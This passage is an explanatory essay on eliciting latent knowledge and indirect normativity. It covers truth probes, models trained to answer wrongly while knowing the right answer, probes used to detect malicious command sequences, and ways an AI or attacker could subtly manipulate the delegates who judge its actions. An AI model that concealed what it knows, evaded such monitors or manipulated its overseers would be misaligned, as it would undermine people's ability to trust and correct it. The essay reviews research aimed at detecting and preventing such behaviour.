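Even for the glass copy, honesty in this sense may not be enough. People with different stakes, such as the guide and the dealer, need to know the probability to decide, and a best guess leaves it out. Friedl and colleagues mention asking for the probability instead, but they chose the best guess partly because today's language models mostly make plain assertions.

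### Looking for truth inside a model

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find what a language model knows without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses a probe, a simple function that turns a model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally) into a score. The researchers append "Yes" to a question and then "No", and record the activations each time. The probe turns these into *p*⁺, the probability that "Yes" is right, and *p*⁻, the probability that "No" is right. Training minimises

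(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns both probabilities near 0.5. The hope was that truth would stand out because it is consistent in this way.

Features other than truth can be consistent too. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that if a prompt mentions a character's opinion, the probe may learn whether an answer agrees with the character. On a yes-or-no question, the character agrees with one of the two answers, just as one of them is true, so a probe that tracks agreement achieves an equally low loss.

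The contrast-consistent search loss is also badly suited to questions that have no answer. A probe that gives 0.5 to both "Yes" and "No" for the repaired diamond satisfies the first term but incurs a penalty of 0.25 on the second, while a probe that confidently picks either side incurs none. The loss therefore pushes the probe to take a side, whereas ARC's forgiving rule would let the reporter give either answer about the diamond without penalty.

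A second line of work from 2023 was more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Such a model can work out the right answer while giving a wrong one, and probes on its middle layers usually recovered the right answer. But the probes were trained on labels, and the researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the errors themselves.

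Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods of this kind still work on less convenient data. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models from Llama 3.1, a family of open language models. Some of the methods used no labels. Others trained a probe on an easy, labeled set of number comparisons and relied on it carrying over to hard cases, much as ARC's obvious training method relies on generalization.

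In one test, the model had to say which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a sentence attributing one of the answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Adding stray punctuation to one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. In another test, the model judged political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, almost every method tracked whether it was left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether it was true. Only averages over many probes did better. A normalisation technique that other researchers had proposed to counter such distractions made no appreciable difference.

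They also tested whether the methods could pick out malicious sequences of computer commands when 99% or all of the training examples were safe, as an overseer would expect. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only the probe trained on number comparisons beat 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

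All of these questions have answers, and the correct solution to the maths problem doesn't depend on anybody's values. The methods failed because something else in the activations was easier to find. This supports the theorem's warning about feedback and extends it to methods that read a model's internal state, which can also pick out the wrong signal.

### Confident scores on questions without an agreed answer

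Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths problems with political claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should be a fundamental part of personal liberty. They had rewritten these claims so that nobody could objectively label them correct or incorrect. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

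To measure this, they asked how much of the overall spread in scores came from the maths. If *G* stands for the scores on maths and *P* for the scores on political claims, their measure is

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*_G − *μ*_P)²],

where Var is the variance and *μ* the average. Suppose, for illustration, that a method gives every correct solution a score of +1 and every incorrect one a score of −1, in equal numbers.

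| Scores on the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
| All +1 | 67% |

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method got less than 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If a method's average score is the same for maths and political statements, a result below 60% means that its political scores are spread at least 82% as widely as its maths scores. So methods that could tell right from wrong solutions also gave confident scores to statements about whether people have a right to guns.

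The measure can mislead because a poor result can have causes other than overconfidence. Contrast-consistent search did poorly partly because it sorted statements by dataset. Prompting the model with its own earlier answers was a clearer failure, since it ranked the maths solutions well but was still too confident about politics.

One of the comparison methods, which did have labels, was a probe trained to give political claims a score of 0.5, and it separated the two kinds of statement well. So a probe can avoid confident answers to open questions if somebody tells it which questions are open. Someone has to decide that first, however, and this test made the distinction easy because a probe can tell politics from arithmetic by topic alone. Topic would not help it separate an open question from a settled one about the same stone.

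Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that can label a statement true, false or neither. "Neither" applies when the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the statement and its negation. In 16 open models, they found a signal for "neither" distinct from the signals for true and false. A reporter would need this kind of signal to answer that the facts leave a question open.

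But their examples were sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which seem to be about invented places. A model that scores this as "neither" lacks knowledge, and learning what Staakess was would fill the gap. Their definition would also label the repaired diamond "neither" if the model gave 60% support to "the same" and the threshold were 80%. The owner would then get the same label for missing evidence and for an open question.

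### From facts to values

Most research on truth probes avoids these cases by design. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), for example, limits its definition of truth to simple, unambiguous statements that people can label true or false. Probes do fairly well on such statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether earlier successes came merely from the wording of the statements. When trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on translations from Spanish, the published probes get 97% right, while a method that uses only the wording gets 49%.

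Probes are less reliable when the form of a statement changes. Probes trained only on "larger than" statements got 7% of "smaller than" statements right in one model and 55% in a bigger one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that a probe trained on plain statements gets their negations almost perfectly backwards in early layers but handles them well in middle layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes carry over between most kinds of true and false statement but fail on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together fixes most of this.

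If truth probes also worked on evaluative statements, that might mean models treat "is this good?" much like "is this true?". In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements, such as that abortion should be legal, and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They extracted the direction along which its activations varied most. They then had the model judge simple statements about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b", and derived a truth direction from those. The alphabet statements' scores along the two directions correlated at 0.995.

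Researchers could also change the model's answers to factual questions by pushing its activations along the direction they had found with value statements. When they pushed towards the wrong answer, the model often invented reasons for it. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, it wrote that "i" comes before "h".

This result is weaker evidence against separating facts from values than it first appears, because the alphabet statements fall into two groups, true and false, and any two directions that separate the groups cleanly will give highly correlated scores. The direction may also track assent, the model's readiness to agree with whatever it is given. Lu and colleagues call it the "valence-assent axis", and they found that pushing along it also affects choices between positive and negative words, so assent is probably not all it tracks. A model can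 assent to "the guard is happy" as readily as to "the stone is glass", so a probe that tracks assent would give both sentences a high score, and the owner could not tell from the score which of them describes a settled fact.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, compared truth and morality directly but trained separate probes for each. They used 9,192 uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia for truth, half of them true, and 8,000 first-person actions in matched pairs for morality, such as telling a supervisor that one is ill when this is true and when it is false. While training the probes, they did not tell the model whose view to take. On new uncontroversial items, the truth probes were 94–99% accurate and the morality probes about 99%.

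The researchers then told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and ran the same probes on controversial statements. The median probability that the probes gave to conservative moral stances being acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal instruction, depending on the type of probe, and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. Results for contested factual claims also shifted. One truth probe gave claims that liberals tend to endorse a median probability of being true of 86% with no instruction, 98% under the liberal instruction, and well below 50% under the conservative one.

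Whether massive fraud took place in the 2020 US election has an answer, so a truth probe has failed to recover it if the probe's reading changes with the instruction. But whether it is acceptable to own a gun may have no answer that the model could learn, and there the morality probe's reading reflects whichever point of view the model has taken on.

Nearly all the probes stayed accurate under both instructions on uncontroversial items, whether moral or factual. They were unstable on items people disagree about, including factual ones. These results fit the suggestion that a reporter could learn "harm" from clear cases without a theory of harm. They also fit Miles's argument that clear cases do not determine the unclear ones, since the contested verdicts in this experiment depended on a political outlook, which the clear cases had left open.

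### What a probe reads

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but this isn't enough to show that the model believes it. Philosophers who think of beliefs as representations would look for a state inside the model that stands for the claim, while those who think of beliefs as dispositions would look at how the model behaves across many situations. Friedl and colleagues avoid choosing between these views by representing beliefs as a causal model of the environment, which their definitions refer to. Applying their definition of honesty to a real network requires finding that causal model first.

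Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out one obstacle, which is that researchers train probes on labels that reflect what people know, and this may differ from what the model has learned. People can look at a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model that never encountered Bissau has learned nothing about its location for the probe to find. Probe scores are also ambiguous, because 0.5 can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad.

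It is also unclear whose beliefs the probe is reading. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models. They warn that probes probably capture an overlap between the truth and what people widely believe, because language models learn by imitating human text. Where the two differ, the probe may follow popular belief, as the human simulator would. Similarly, when Llama is instructed to answer as a conservative, its activations shift, but this could be a change in what it believes or only a good imitation of a conservative.

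One way to make progress is to test signals for more than accuracy. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a signal that distinguishes coherent from incoherent sentences and can be read before the model answers. The paper does not call the signal a concept, and would do so only if the signal also generalised to new kinds of rule, appeared in other models and played a causal part in the model's judgements. The same tests would help identify signals of truth. If altering a signal changes the model's predictions, that signal is a better candidate for a belief than one that only correlates with the labels.

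These tests work less well for open questions. The predictor's forecasts don't depend on whether the repaired stone counts as "the same diamond", so the predictor may have no belief about this for a probe to find, only a representation of how people use the phrase.

None of these experiments directly tests a question of this kind, where a familiar concept is stretched to a case it was never meant to cover. The political claims involve contested values, and the invented cities involve missing knowledge. A direct test could train a probe on diamonds with 2% or 95% new atoms, then compare its scores on diamonds with 40% new atoms and on ordinary diamonds whose history the model doesn't know. If both sets of scores were near 0.5, the probe's scores would not distinguish an open question from an unknown fact. If the scores at 40% were confidently high or low, the probe would be using a meaning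 that the owner had neither chosen nor been told about.

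## Leaving the open questions to future deliberation

When the facts leave a question open, as they do for the repaired diamond, the owner can pick an answer himself or let someone else choose. Christiano and colleagues propose that he leave it to people who have had longer to think, starting with himself tomorrow. Their plan is a form of indirect normativity that differs from older forms mainly in who does the thinking.

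### Earlier versions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. Here Fred lacks a single fact. But if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of artificial intelligence, he would have to learn whole sciences and face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask before he could say what he would want a powerful AI to do. By then he might be a person whom today's Fred would not recognise.

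Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would predict the result from what it knows about people's minds, without anyone going through this process, and look for wishes that the predictions for different people have in common.

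A prediction of what people would want deserves less weight when the wish is hard to predict, contradicts itself, or is one the present person could not understand even with an explanation. Yudkowsky thought that in those cases an AI should be much slower to promote something than to prevent something. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

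Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, describes a later version in which the AI would do what existing people would want if, among other things, they knew everything it knew. The entry recommends this only to builders who are extremely confident they can align an AI on complicated targets. This version also requires much more than narrow elicitation, because a person who knew everything the AI knew would have learned its concepts as well as its facts.

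Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely. He proposed placing a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain in an imaginary environment with powerful resources, then adopting whatever values the simulated person eventually settled on. To his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

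A reply, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objected that this formalises only how to hand the job to simulated people, not how they should do it. It preferred to work out how humans make decisions and then idealise that procedure by the procedure's own criteria. The objection describes the proposal accurately, but handing over the job is what appeals to anyone who hopes to postpone specifying values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form of the idea. A person who cannot write down her utility function can still define the utility of a world as how good she would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

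The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity" and gave the idea its best-known treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that people's present moral beliefs are probably wrong in ways they cannot see, so a system that reasons better than they do should do much of the work of choosing values. Besides Yudkowsky's proposal, he considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. The AI would then do the deliberating, and people's wishes would count only if morality gives them weight.

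### Choosing a delegate

Christiano came to doubt that an AI could reason about a definition as abstract as his 2012 one, even if the AI was capable enough to acquire power. He also worried that imaginary people in imaginary surroundings might reach conclusions that real people would not. The version in the ELK report therefore relies on people who could really exist, living under the protection of their AI, and on predictions that should be fairly easy for the AI to make.

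Suppose the AI is considering many actions, each of which leads to a different possible world. Most of these worlds contain people to whom the owner could hand his judgement, and Christiano and his co-authors call such a person a delegate. Usually the delegate is the owner himself a little later, because people tend to trust slightly older versions of themselves. It could also be someone else, for example if he is about to die or knows somebody wiser. In a simple world without chance, the procedure is as follows:

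1. The owner puts narrow questions to the reporter about what happens to each possible delegate, and picks his favourite, *H*₁.
2. The AI predicts whom *H*₁ would pick from the same set of worlds, given answers to *H*₁'s own questions. That person is *H*₂.
3. The AI repeats this for *H*₃, *H*₄ and so on, for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that, by its prediction, the last delegate, *H*_limit, would like best.

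The owner's "favourite" is the person whose decisions he most trusts. He looks at what happened to each candidate over a day or so and decides how much he likes it, without trying to calculate what will happen in the long run if he trusts that person. Two AI systems could help him by debating which candidate is the better choice, as long as each had to back up its claims about the future with the reporter's answers.

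The owner only has to say whether he would trust the delegate's judgement. He doesn't have to settle whether the delegate is still the same person as him, just as Alice didn't have to settle whether Bob with a machine in his brain was still Bob.

### From a missed meal to an alien form of life

Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock the owner's door tonight and whether to send machines to mine a distant moon. The mining would destroy something unfamiliar that grows slowly on the moon's rocks. Nobody knows whether the growth matters morally, or even which facts about it would settle the question.

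The first round is the example that Christiano and his co-authors give. The two candidates are the owner tomorrow if the AI locks the door and the owner tomorrow if it does not. According to the reporter, the first has eaten and the second has missed a meal. They otherwise differ little, so the owner picks the one who has eaten, who becomes *H*₁.

In the second round, the AI has to predict what *H*₁ would say, since he doesn't exist yet. Suppose *H*₁ is comparing two possible versions of himself from the next day. One spent the day with a friend who studies animal minds, and slept well. The other stayed up all night quarrelling with strangers. *H*₁ can use the reporter to learn where each man was, whom he met and whether he was free to leave. He would rather trust the man who slept, so that man becomes *H*₂.

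The third round to consider is that of the 10,000th delegate, who, with one handover a day, lives about 27 years from now. Suppose that by then people have studied the growth on the moon, developed concepts for kinds of mind that nobody can describe today, and argued about them for a decade. The 10,000th delegate passes his judgement to a woman who has followed the arguments and has nothing to gain from the mine. If the chain stops with her, she is *H*_limit, and the AI has to work out which of tonight's actions she would prefer. She concludes that the growth matters, so the AI leaves the moon alone.

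The reporter only had to answer narrow questions about meals, sleep and locked doors, not whether the growth matters or whether the owner had a good day. People judged what made one candidate more trustworthy than another, and the question about the moon went to someone in a better position to answer it. Christiano and his co-authors hope that dividing the questions this way will make the sufficiency claim true.

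The AI can't foresee the woman's conclusion, and Christiano and his co-authors do not expect any AI to predict the thoughts of distant people in detail. But it can predict that she would be unhappy to find the growth destroyed before she had made up her mind, or to find that people no longer had the means to act on her conclusion. So the AI keeps people safe, gains influence that they can use for many purposes, and waits for her to decide.

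Suppose it gives a 10% chance that she will decide the growth matters, in which case she would consider destroying it 100 times as bad as delaying the mine. Mining tonight then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 delays and avoids only one. The 10% is easier to interpret than the reporter's "60%" for the repaired diamond, because it is a forecast of a verdict that someone may actually give.

How much weight such a verdict deserves depends on why the question was open. If people today lack a concept, learning may supply the answer, and chains that start from different people should tend to arrive at it. If the concept of moral worth doesn't settle whether the thing on the moon has it, the woman is making a decision rather than discovering an answer, and a chain through other delegates might have ended in the opposite decision. The procedure then determines who gets to answer. Whether idealized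 deliberation gives her any special authority to do so is a separate dispute.

### Where the simple version breaks down

Because the real world contains chance, the owner can't choose exactly who he will be tomorrow, only an action that makes some versions of himself more probable than others. Each round then produces a probability distribution over delegates, and a randomly chosen member of one distribution judges the next. If most members would mildly like to mine the moon and a few are horrified by the idea, somebody needs a rule for weighing the two groups. Yudkowsky faced the same problem with living people, and suggested that a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Christiano and his co-authors say that adding up the delegates' preferences is not straightforward, though they expect a solution. Until there is one, whoever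 sets up the chain has to supply at least a provisional rule, and that rule is a judgement about values.

A delegate may also regret an earlier choice. For example, he may notice that the AI has no way to get him supper tonight and wish it had acted differently last week. This regret is useful information because the AI should avoid leading people into such positions, but using it makes the procedure much more complicated.

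The most serious difficulty for ELK is that the AI must say what the owner would reply next week if it took one action now and another later, for a great many actions it will never take. Christiano and his co-authors aren't sure that this is reasonable to ask. They find it plausible only because any system that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly. A predictor's state contains facts like whether the owner ate supper, but it may not contain what he would have said in a week that never happens. The procedure could therefore need more than narrow elicitation offers, even if none of its questions involved values.

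### Keeping the judge out of the world

One could score each possible world by asking its people how happy they are with it, since they know it best. But an AI optimizing for a high score could exploit this, because persuading people to be delighted with very little may be easier than making money in a competitive economy.

Suppose the AI compares two plans. Under the first, it earns a lot for people, and they rate their world 6 out of 10 because they can see what they still lack. Under the second, it earns almost nothing but persuades everyone to be content, and they rate their world 10. If the AI chooses by how people rate their own world, it picks the second plan.

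Christiano and his co-authors therefore want the judge to come from a different possible world. She questions the present AI about both plans, just as the vault's owner questions it about a predicted video. She learns that under the second plan people have no savings and can no longer do most of what they used to care about, and she rates it 2. The AI gains nothing by changing the minds of the people in that world, because the judge is not one of them. This is a version of decoupled reinforcement learning, an earlier proposal for training AI systems.

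A drawback of the separation is that the judge may not share the preferences of the people whose lives she is judging. Someone who grew up in a religious community might give a low score to a world where people had drifted away from religion and were glad of it, and it would be hard to tell whether she had detected manipulation or just had different preferences. Judges may also favour their own world. Christiano has acknowledged that people who notice a mistake in their past might keep quiet about it, because if the AI took their regret into account it would choose a different past, and they would never exist. He and his co-authors still think the basic idea can probably work.

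The separate judge protects only the scores. An attacker, or the AI itself, could still influence the people in the chain in ways they don't notice, so the plan needs another defence against that.

### What the plan assumes

Christiano and his co-authors state four assumptions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
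- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and meanwhile do "the basics" by present moral standards. Doing the basics does not get in the way of acquiring resources.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people involved are basically reasonable and can do basic reasoning about their own situation.

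The standard for the last two is that the reasoning in the ELK report itself must be possible. Christiano had earlier grouped the first two as "strategy stealing", the idea that an AI working for people can copy whatever an AI with other aims would do to gain influence, and hold that influence on people's behalf.

Whether the first assumption holds depends on how the cost of safety grows. Suppose two AI systems would otherwise get richer at the same rate, but one spends 2% of its wealth every year on protecting people. After 50 years it has 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of what its rival has. If protection costs a fixed sum instead, it eventually becomes a negligible share of the AI's wealth. Food and shelter look more like a fixed sum, but the cost of defence against the rival may rise with the rival's power.

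Competition is also why the AI has to think about the far future. If no AI can gain lasting influence, the owner's AI can safely concentrate on the next few years. If some AI can, it must already be able to reason about resources that later copies of itself will use to get more resources, which is much like reasoning about a chain of delegates. Christiano and his co-authors therefore hope for good outcomes if the owner's AI is as smart as its rivals, understands people moderately well, and answers honestly about the futures it predicts. A solution to ELK would provide the honest answers but not the other two conditions.

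The second assumption already contains some values. Somebody has to say what the basics are before the first handover, and present moral standards differ on whether the basics include, for instance, decent treatment of farm animals. People who believe a great wrong is happening now may also not accept a future spent mostly waiting.

### A long chain of handovers

Any delegate might trust the wrong person, who then makes the next choice. If each handover goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and mistakes are never corrected, the probability that a chain of *n* handovers ends with a trustworthy delegate is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

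| Risk per handover | 100 handovers | 10,000 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% |

Ten thousand daily handovers take only 27 years, so the risk per handover would have to be tiny. Making fewer handovers would help if the risk came from choosing, but not if it came from the passing of time, since a person can change as much between two monthly handovers as over thirty daily ones.

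Christiano and his co-authors reply that ordinary life has the same structure. People make choices every day that affect what kind of person they will be tomorrow, and their hope of ending up with good opinions rests on a "bucket brigade" of this sort, with or without AI. Under the plan, an AI also learns what kind of tomorrow they want and helps to bring it about, and they can still be as cautious about growing and learning as before. Christiano and his co-authors say it is not at all clear that this process leads somewhere good, but that the question seems basically the same as it would be without AI.

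This is a good reply, because people notice mistakes and recover, so ordinary lives go irreversibly wrong less often than the table suggests. If, at each step, a chain that is on course goes wrong with probability *e* and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability *r*, then in the long run it is on course a share *r*/(*e* + *r*) of the time. With *e* at 1%, that share is about 91% if *r* is 10%, but about 9% if *r* is 0.1%. So recovery matters as much as the error rate, and some mistakes make recovery unlikely. For example, a man who has joined a cult will probably hand over to someone more devout, whereas a man who has taken up gambling may regret it and hand over to a version of himself who has stopped.

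The comparison with ordinary life is less convincing when there are many candidates, because nobody going to bed chooses from thousands of possible selves. Suppose that one possible self in a thousand looks perfect only because something has gone wrong with him that the owner would not notice. If the owner compares two candidates, the chance that at least one is flawed in this way is about 0.2%. If the AI searches through a thousand, the chance is about 63%, and the owner is likely to choose the flawed candidate because he looks perfect. Christiano and his co-authors briefly note that the person one picks may be unusually likely to choose badly, and say that it may then be better to delegate to a range of people. That would help, but it would give up some of the benefit of choosing at all.

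All of these figures also depend on a standard for what counts as going wrong. Fred's descendants might reject most of what Fred believes, either because they were corrupted or because they were educated. Measuring *e* requires telling these apart, which requires a view about which changes in a person are improvements.

The delegates may never find the answers, even if nothing goes wrong. Christiano and his co-authors answer that future people can build any tool that present people might have built, including other kinds of AI, and can develop over many generations, so if they can't work out what to do, there was not much hope in the first place. Their argument applies to any question that is still open when future people get to it.

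### Questions that cannot wait

A question can wait if the AI can reasonably make sure that people can still act on either answer later. For example, if the AI keeps the carbon atoms it removed from the repaired diamond in a labelled jar, the owner can take ten years to decide whether the stone is still his grandmother's, and the AI can reverse the repair if he decides it is not. If the AI has sold the atoms, it can't reverse the repair, so more time to think won't help him much. The question about the growth on the moon can also wait, unless people need what lies under it.

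Yudkowsky's rule about the cheesecake covers these cases because each involves something we can refrain from destroying. The rule is less useful when every option destroys something, as when doctors disagree about whether a patient is still alive and someone else needs her ventilator.

Other questions could wait without harming the person deciding, but the delay harms someone else. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to discover which common practices of today people will come to see as crimes. The possibilities he listed included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If the AI could foresee that judgment, it could act on it now. If it can foresee only that people will want to have kept their options open, as Christiano and his co-authors expect, chimpanzees will stay in cages until the delegates have finished deliberating.

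People could give chimpanzees more room for now, in case they turn out to matter more than people suppose. This seems clearly right if the precautions are cheap. If they are expensive, someone has to decide how much to spend before the delegates reach a conclusion. That person must rely on present values, because the facts do not settle how much chimpanzees matter. The plan allows for such judgements as part of the basics, but it does not limit how many there will be.

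The chain also has to start with someone. Christiano and his co-authors describe an AI that acts for one human, and say that the same account applies almost word for word to a group of friends, a firm or a bureaucracy. Yudkowsky would have started with everyone then alive and given the programmers no extra votes. Infants and people with severe dementia can't compare possible successors, so others would have to choose for them. If the growth on the moon does matter, its interests should perhaps have counted from the first evening, but under this procedure they count only if some human delegate comes to care about them. The delegates can't settle who should have been included at the start, because a different starting group would have produced different delegates.

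## Whether deliberation can be protected without answering the open questions

The chain of delegates lets the owner of the SmartVault put off questions he can't answer, but only if nothing spoils the delegates' judgement. Hunger, threats and head injuries obviously could, but other changes are harder to classify.

Suppose the owner lets his future self decide, in ten years, whether the growth on the distant moon matters. In the fourth year he joins a silent retreat and returns calm, kind and indifferent to nearly everything he used to care about, including the moon. His sister thinks the retreat damaged him, while his teacher thinks he sees clearly for the first time. They agree about what he ate, how long he slept, what the teacher told him and how his brain changed, but they disagree about whether to trust him to decide if the growth matters.

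### The circularity objection

Cases like this are the basis of an objection to leaving open questions to deliberation. It has five premises:

1. To leave a question to deliberation, people have to choose the conditions of deliberation, such as who deliberates, for how long and under what influences.
2. Whether the conditions are good depends on which influences count as learning and which count as manipulation or damage.
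3. These concepts have border cases that the facts do not settle.
4. Settling a border case takes a judgement about values.
5. Some of the border cases will affect the answer that people reach.

So people have to make some value judgements before the deliberation starts. They can't leave these to the deliberators, because the judgements help determine who the deliberators will be. If the owner asks his later self whether the retreat was good for him, the answer will depend on whether he went.

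The premise about border cases is hard to deny. "Manipulation" is vague, and it is also a thick term, meaning that it both describes and condemns. A factual definition, such as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, seems too broad, because grief, music and kindness also change people's minds without giving them reasons, and few people would call a kind neighbour manipulative.

Letting deliberation take its course is still a choice about its conditions, and a risky one if other people or AI systems are trying to steer the result. This is why Christiano and colleagues refuse to treat whatever would happen by default as the safe option.

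They put more effort into avoiding the premise that good conditions for deliberation depend on sorting influences into kinds. Their plan against subtle manipulation is meant to protect the delegates without anyone having to judge whether an influence is manipulative. Other defenders of deliberation can accept that influences need sorting but deny that the border cases matter much to the result. Even if those cases do matter, the objection shows only that some value judgements must come first, not how many.

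### Influences that look like chance

Christiano and colleagues admit that a person who looks at himself a day from now can tell whether he has eaten and whether anyone has shot him, but not whether everything is going well. Someone may have cleverly talked him into a position he wouldn't really endorse. In a more exotic case, he may have caught a virus that will transform his values over many years but has hardly any noticeable effect in the short run.

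Narrow elicitation can't detect these changes, for the same reason it couldn't detect the tiny machines in Bob's brain that made him say 7. The reporter may describe any cause that people don't understand as chance, and a plan too clever for the owner to follow looks the same to him as noise. So an attacker can change what the owner will believe in five years while leaving him alive, fed and free to go home, and every answer the owner gets about his day will be true.

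The direct remedy would be ambitious elicitation, which Christiano and colleagues doubt their methods can provide. It would also require knowing what the owner would disapprove of. He can say that he disapproves of hypnosis, but he may have no settled view about retreats, and the deliberation was supposed to produce one.

### Averaging over futures that look equally good

Christiano and colleagues therefore don't ask the AI about subtle manipulation. They assume it is rare by default, since it happens only when somebody selects actions very carefully.

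Their example is a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips in the world as possible. Five years after watching it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. Nothing in the five years looks wrong to him, before or afterwards. If the AI judges outcomes by the conclusions he reaches after deliberation, it will count this as a great success and have no reason to warn him about the advertisement.

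Before he sees it, though, he might watch any of many advertisements. He doesn't understand how they interact with his values, so he has no strong preference between them and would be equally willing to delegate to any of the resulting versions of himself. Nearly all of those versions think a world full of paperclips is a bad outcome. The proposal is to give weight to what they think on average.

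Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements, each seen by a different version of the man. The version who will actually exist sees the marketer's and rates the paperclip world 9 out of 10, and the other 999 rate it 1. If the AI asks only the version who will exist, the paperclip world scores 9. If it averages over all of them, the score is (999 × 1 + 9)/1,000, or about 1.01. Averaging lowers the score even if the man doesn't know how the manipulation works or that there was any.

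The delegation procedure already needed answers about actions the AI will never take, and this method also needs answers about actions the marketer could have taken but didn't. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that reasoning about what other agents might have done will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. If the AI is less capable than the marketer, it may know only in the abstract that somebody is trying to influence the man. They hope the abstract reasoning that lets it predict the marketer's success will also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise. They consider this plausible but far from certain.

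In the thread under ARC's announcement, Christiano considered two AI systems that both try to manipulate a person in the same direction. If one fails, the other still succeeds, so varying the choices of only one of them doesn't change what the person ends up wanting. He hoped all the choices could be varied at once but didn't know whether this was realistic.

The average also depends on which possibilities one counts. If the 1,000 advertisements include 900 that would work on the man, the paperclip world scores (900 × 9 + 100 × 1)/1,000, or 8.2. So the method protects people as long as manipulation is rare among the futures it compares. It might fail in a world where most of what people watch comes from someone who knows how to change them.

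### The altered atmosphere

Averaging can also go wrong without any manipulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people need a certain mixture of gases at a certain pressure, and that a slight change causes no immediate trouble but slowly drives them mad, so gradually that an outside observer can't tell anything is wrong.

The AI now compares many possible atmospheres and finds that the normal one is the exception. Using the same invented scores, suppose that people in 999 out of 1,000 atmospheres eventually rate the paperclip world 9, and people breathing ordinary air rate it 1. The average is (999 × 9 + 1)/1,000, or about 8.99, so the AI would conclude that deliberation favours paperclips. In both examples, one version in a thousand disagrees with the rest. That version is the victim in the advertisement example and the only sane one in the atmosphere example, but the average doesn't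 show which.

Christiano and colleagues treat the average as a default that arguments can override. One such argument is that a particular situation is the most similar to the conditions that people are adapted to. With a general preference for keeping people, and groups of people, in the kind of conditions in which they have functioned before, the AI wouldn't need to know why a different atmosphere drives people mad. Where it is unsure, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AI systems to make changes slowly. Christiano and colleagues see this as a general challenge that fast technological change poses to humanity rather than a part of alignment, and they expect a slow, cautious path to work fairly well because no intelligent adversary is involved.

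The objection applies to the word "similar", whichever field the problem belongs to. Ordinary air is an easy case. But for most of their history people also lived in small groups, without writing, and seldom met anyone who disagreed with them about religion. A rule that kept delegates close to these conditions would also rule out libraries. To keep ordinary air and still allow libraries, someone has to judge which departures from the past have improved people's thinking. That judgement is easy here because almost everyone would agree.

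### Wei Dai's question about good arguments

In the thread under ARC's announcement, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about alignment, asked why the method wouldn't filter out good arguments for changing one's values along with the bad ones. A friend might give someone a good argument that is absent from most of the futures that looked equally good beforehand.

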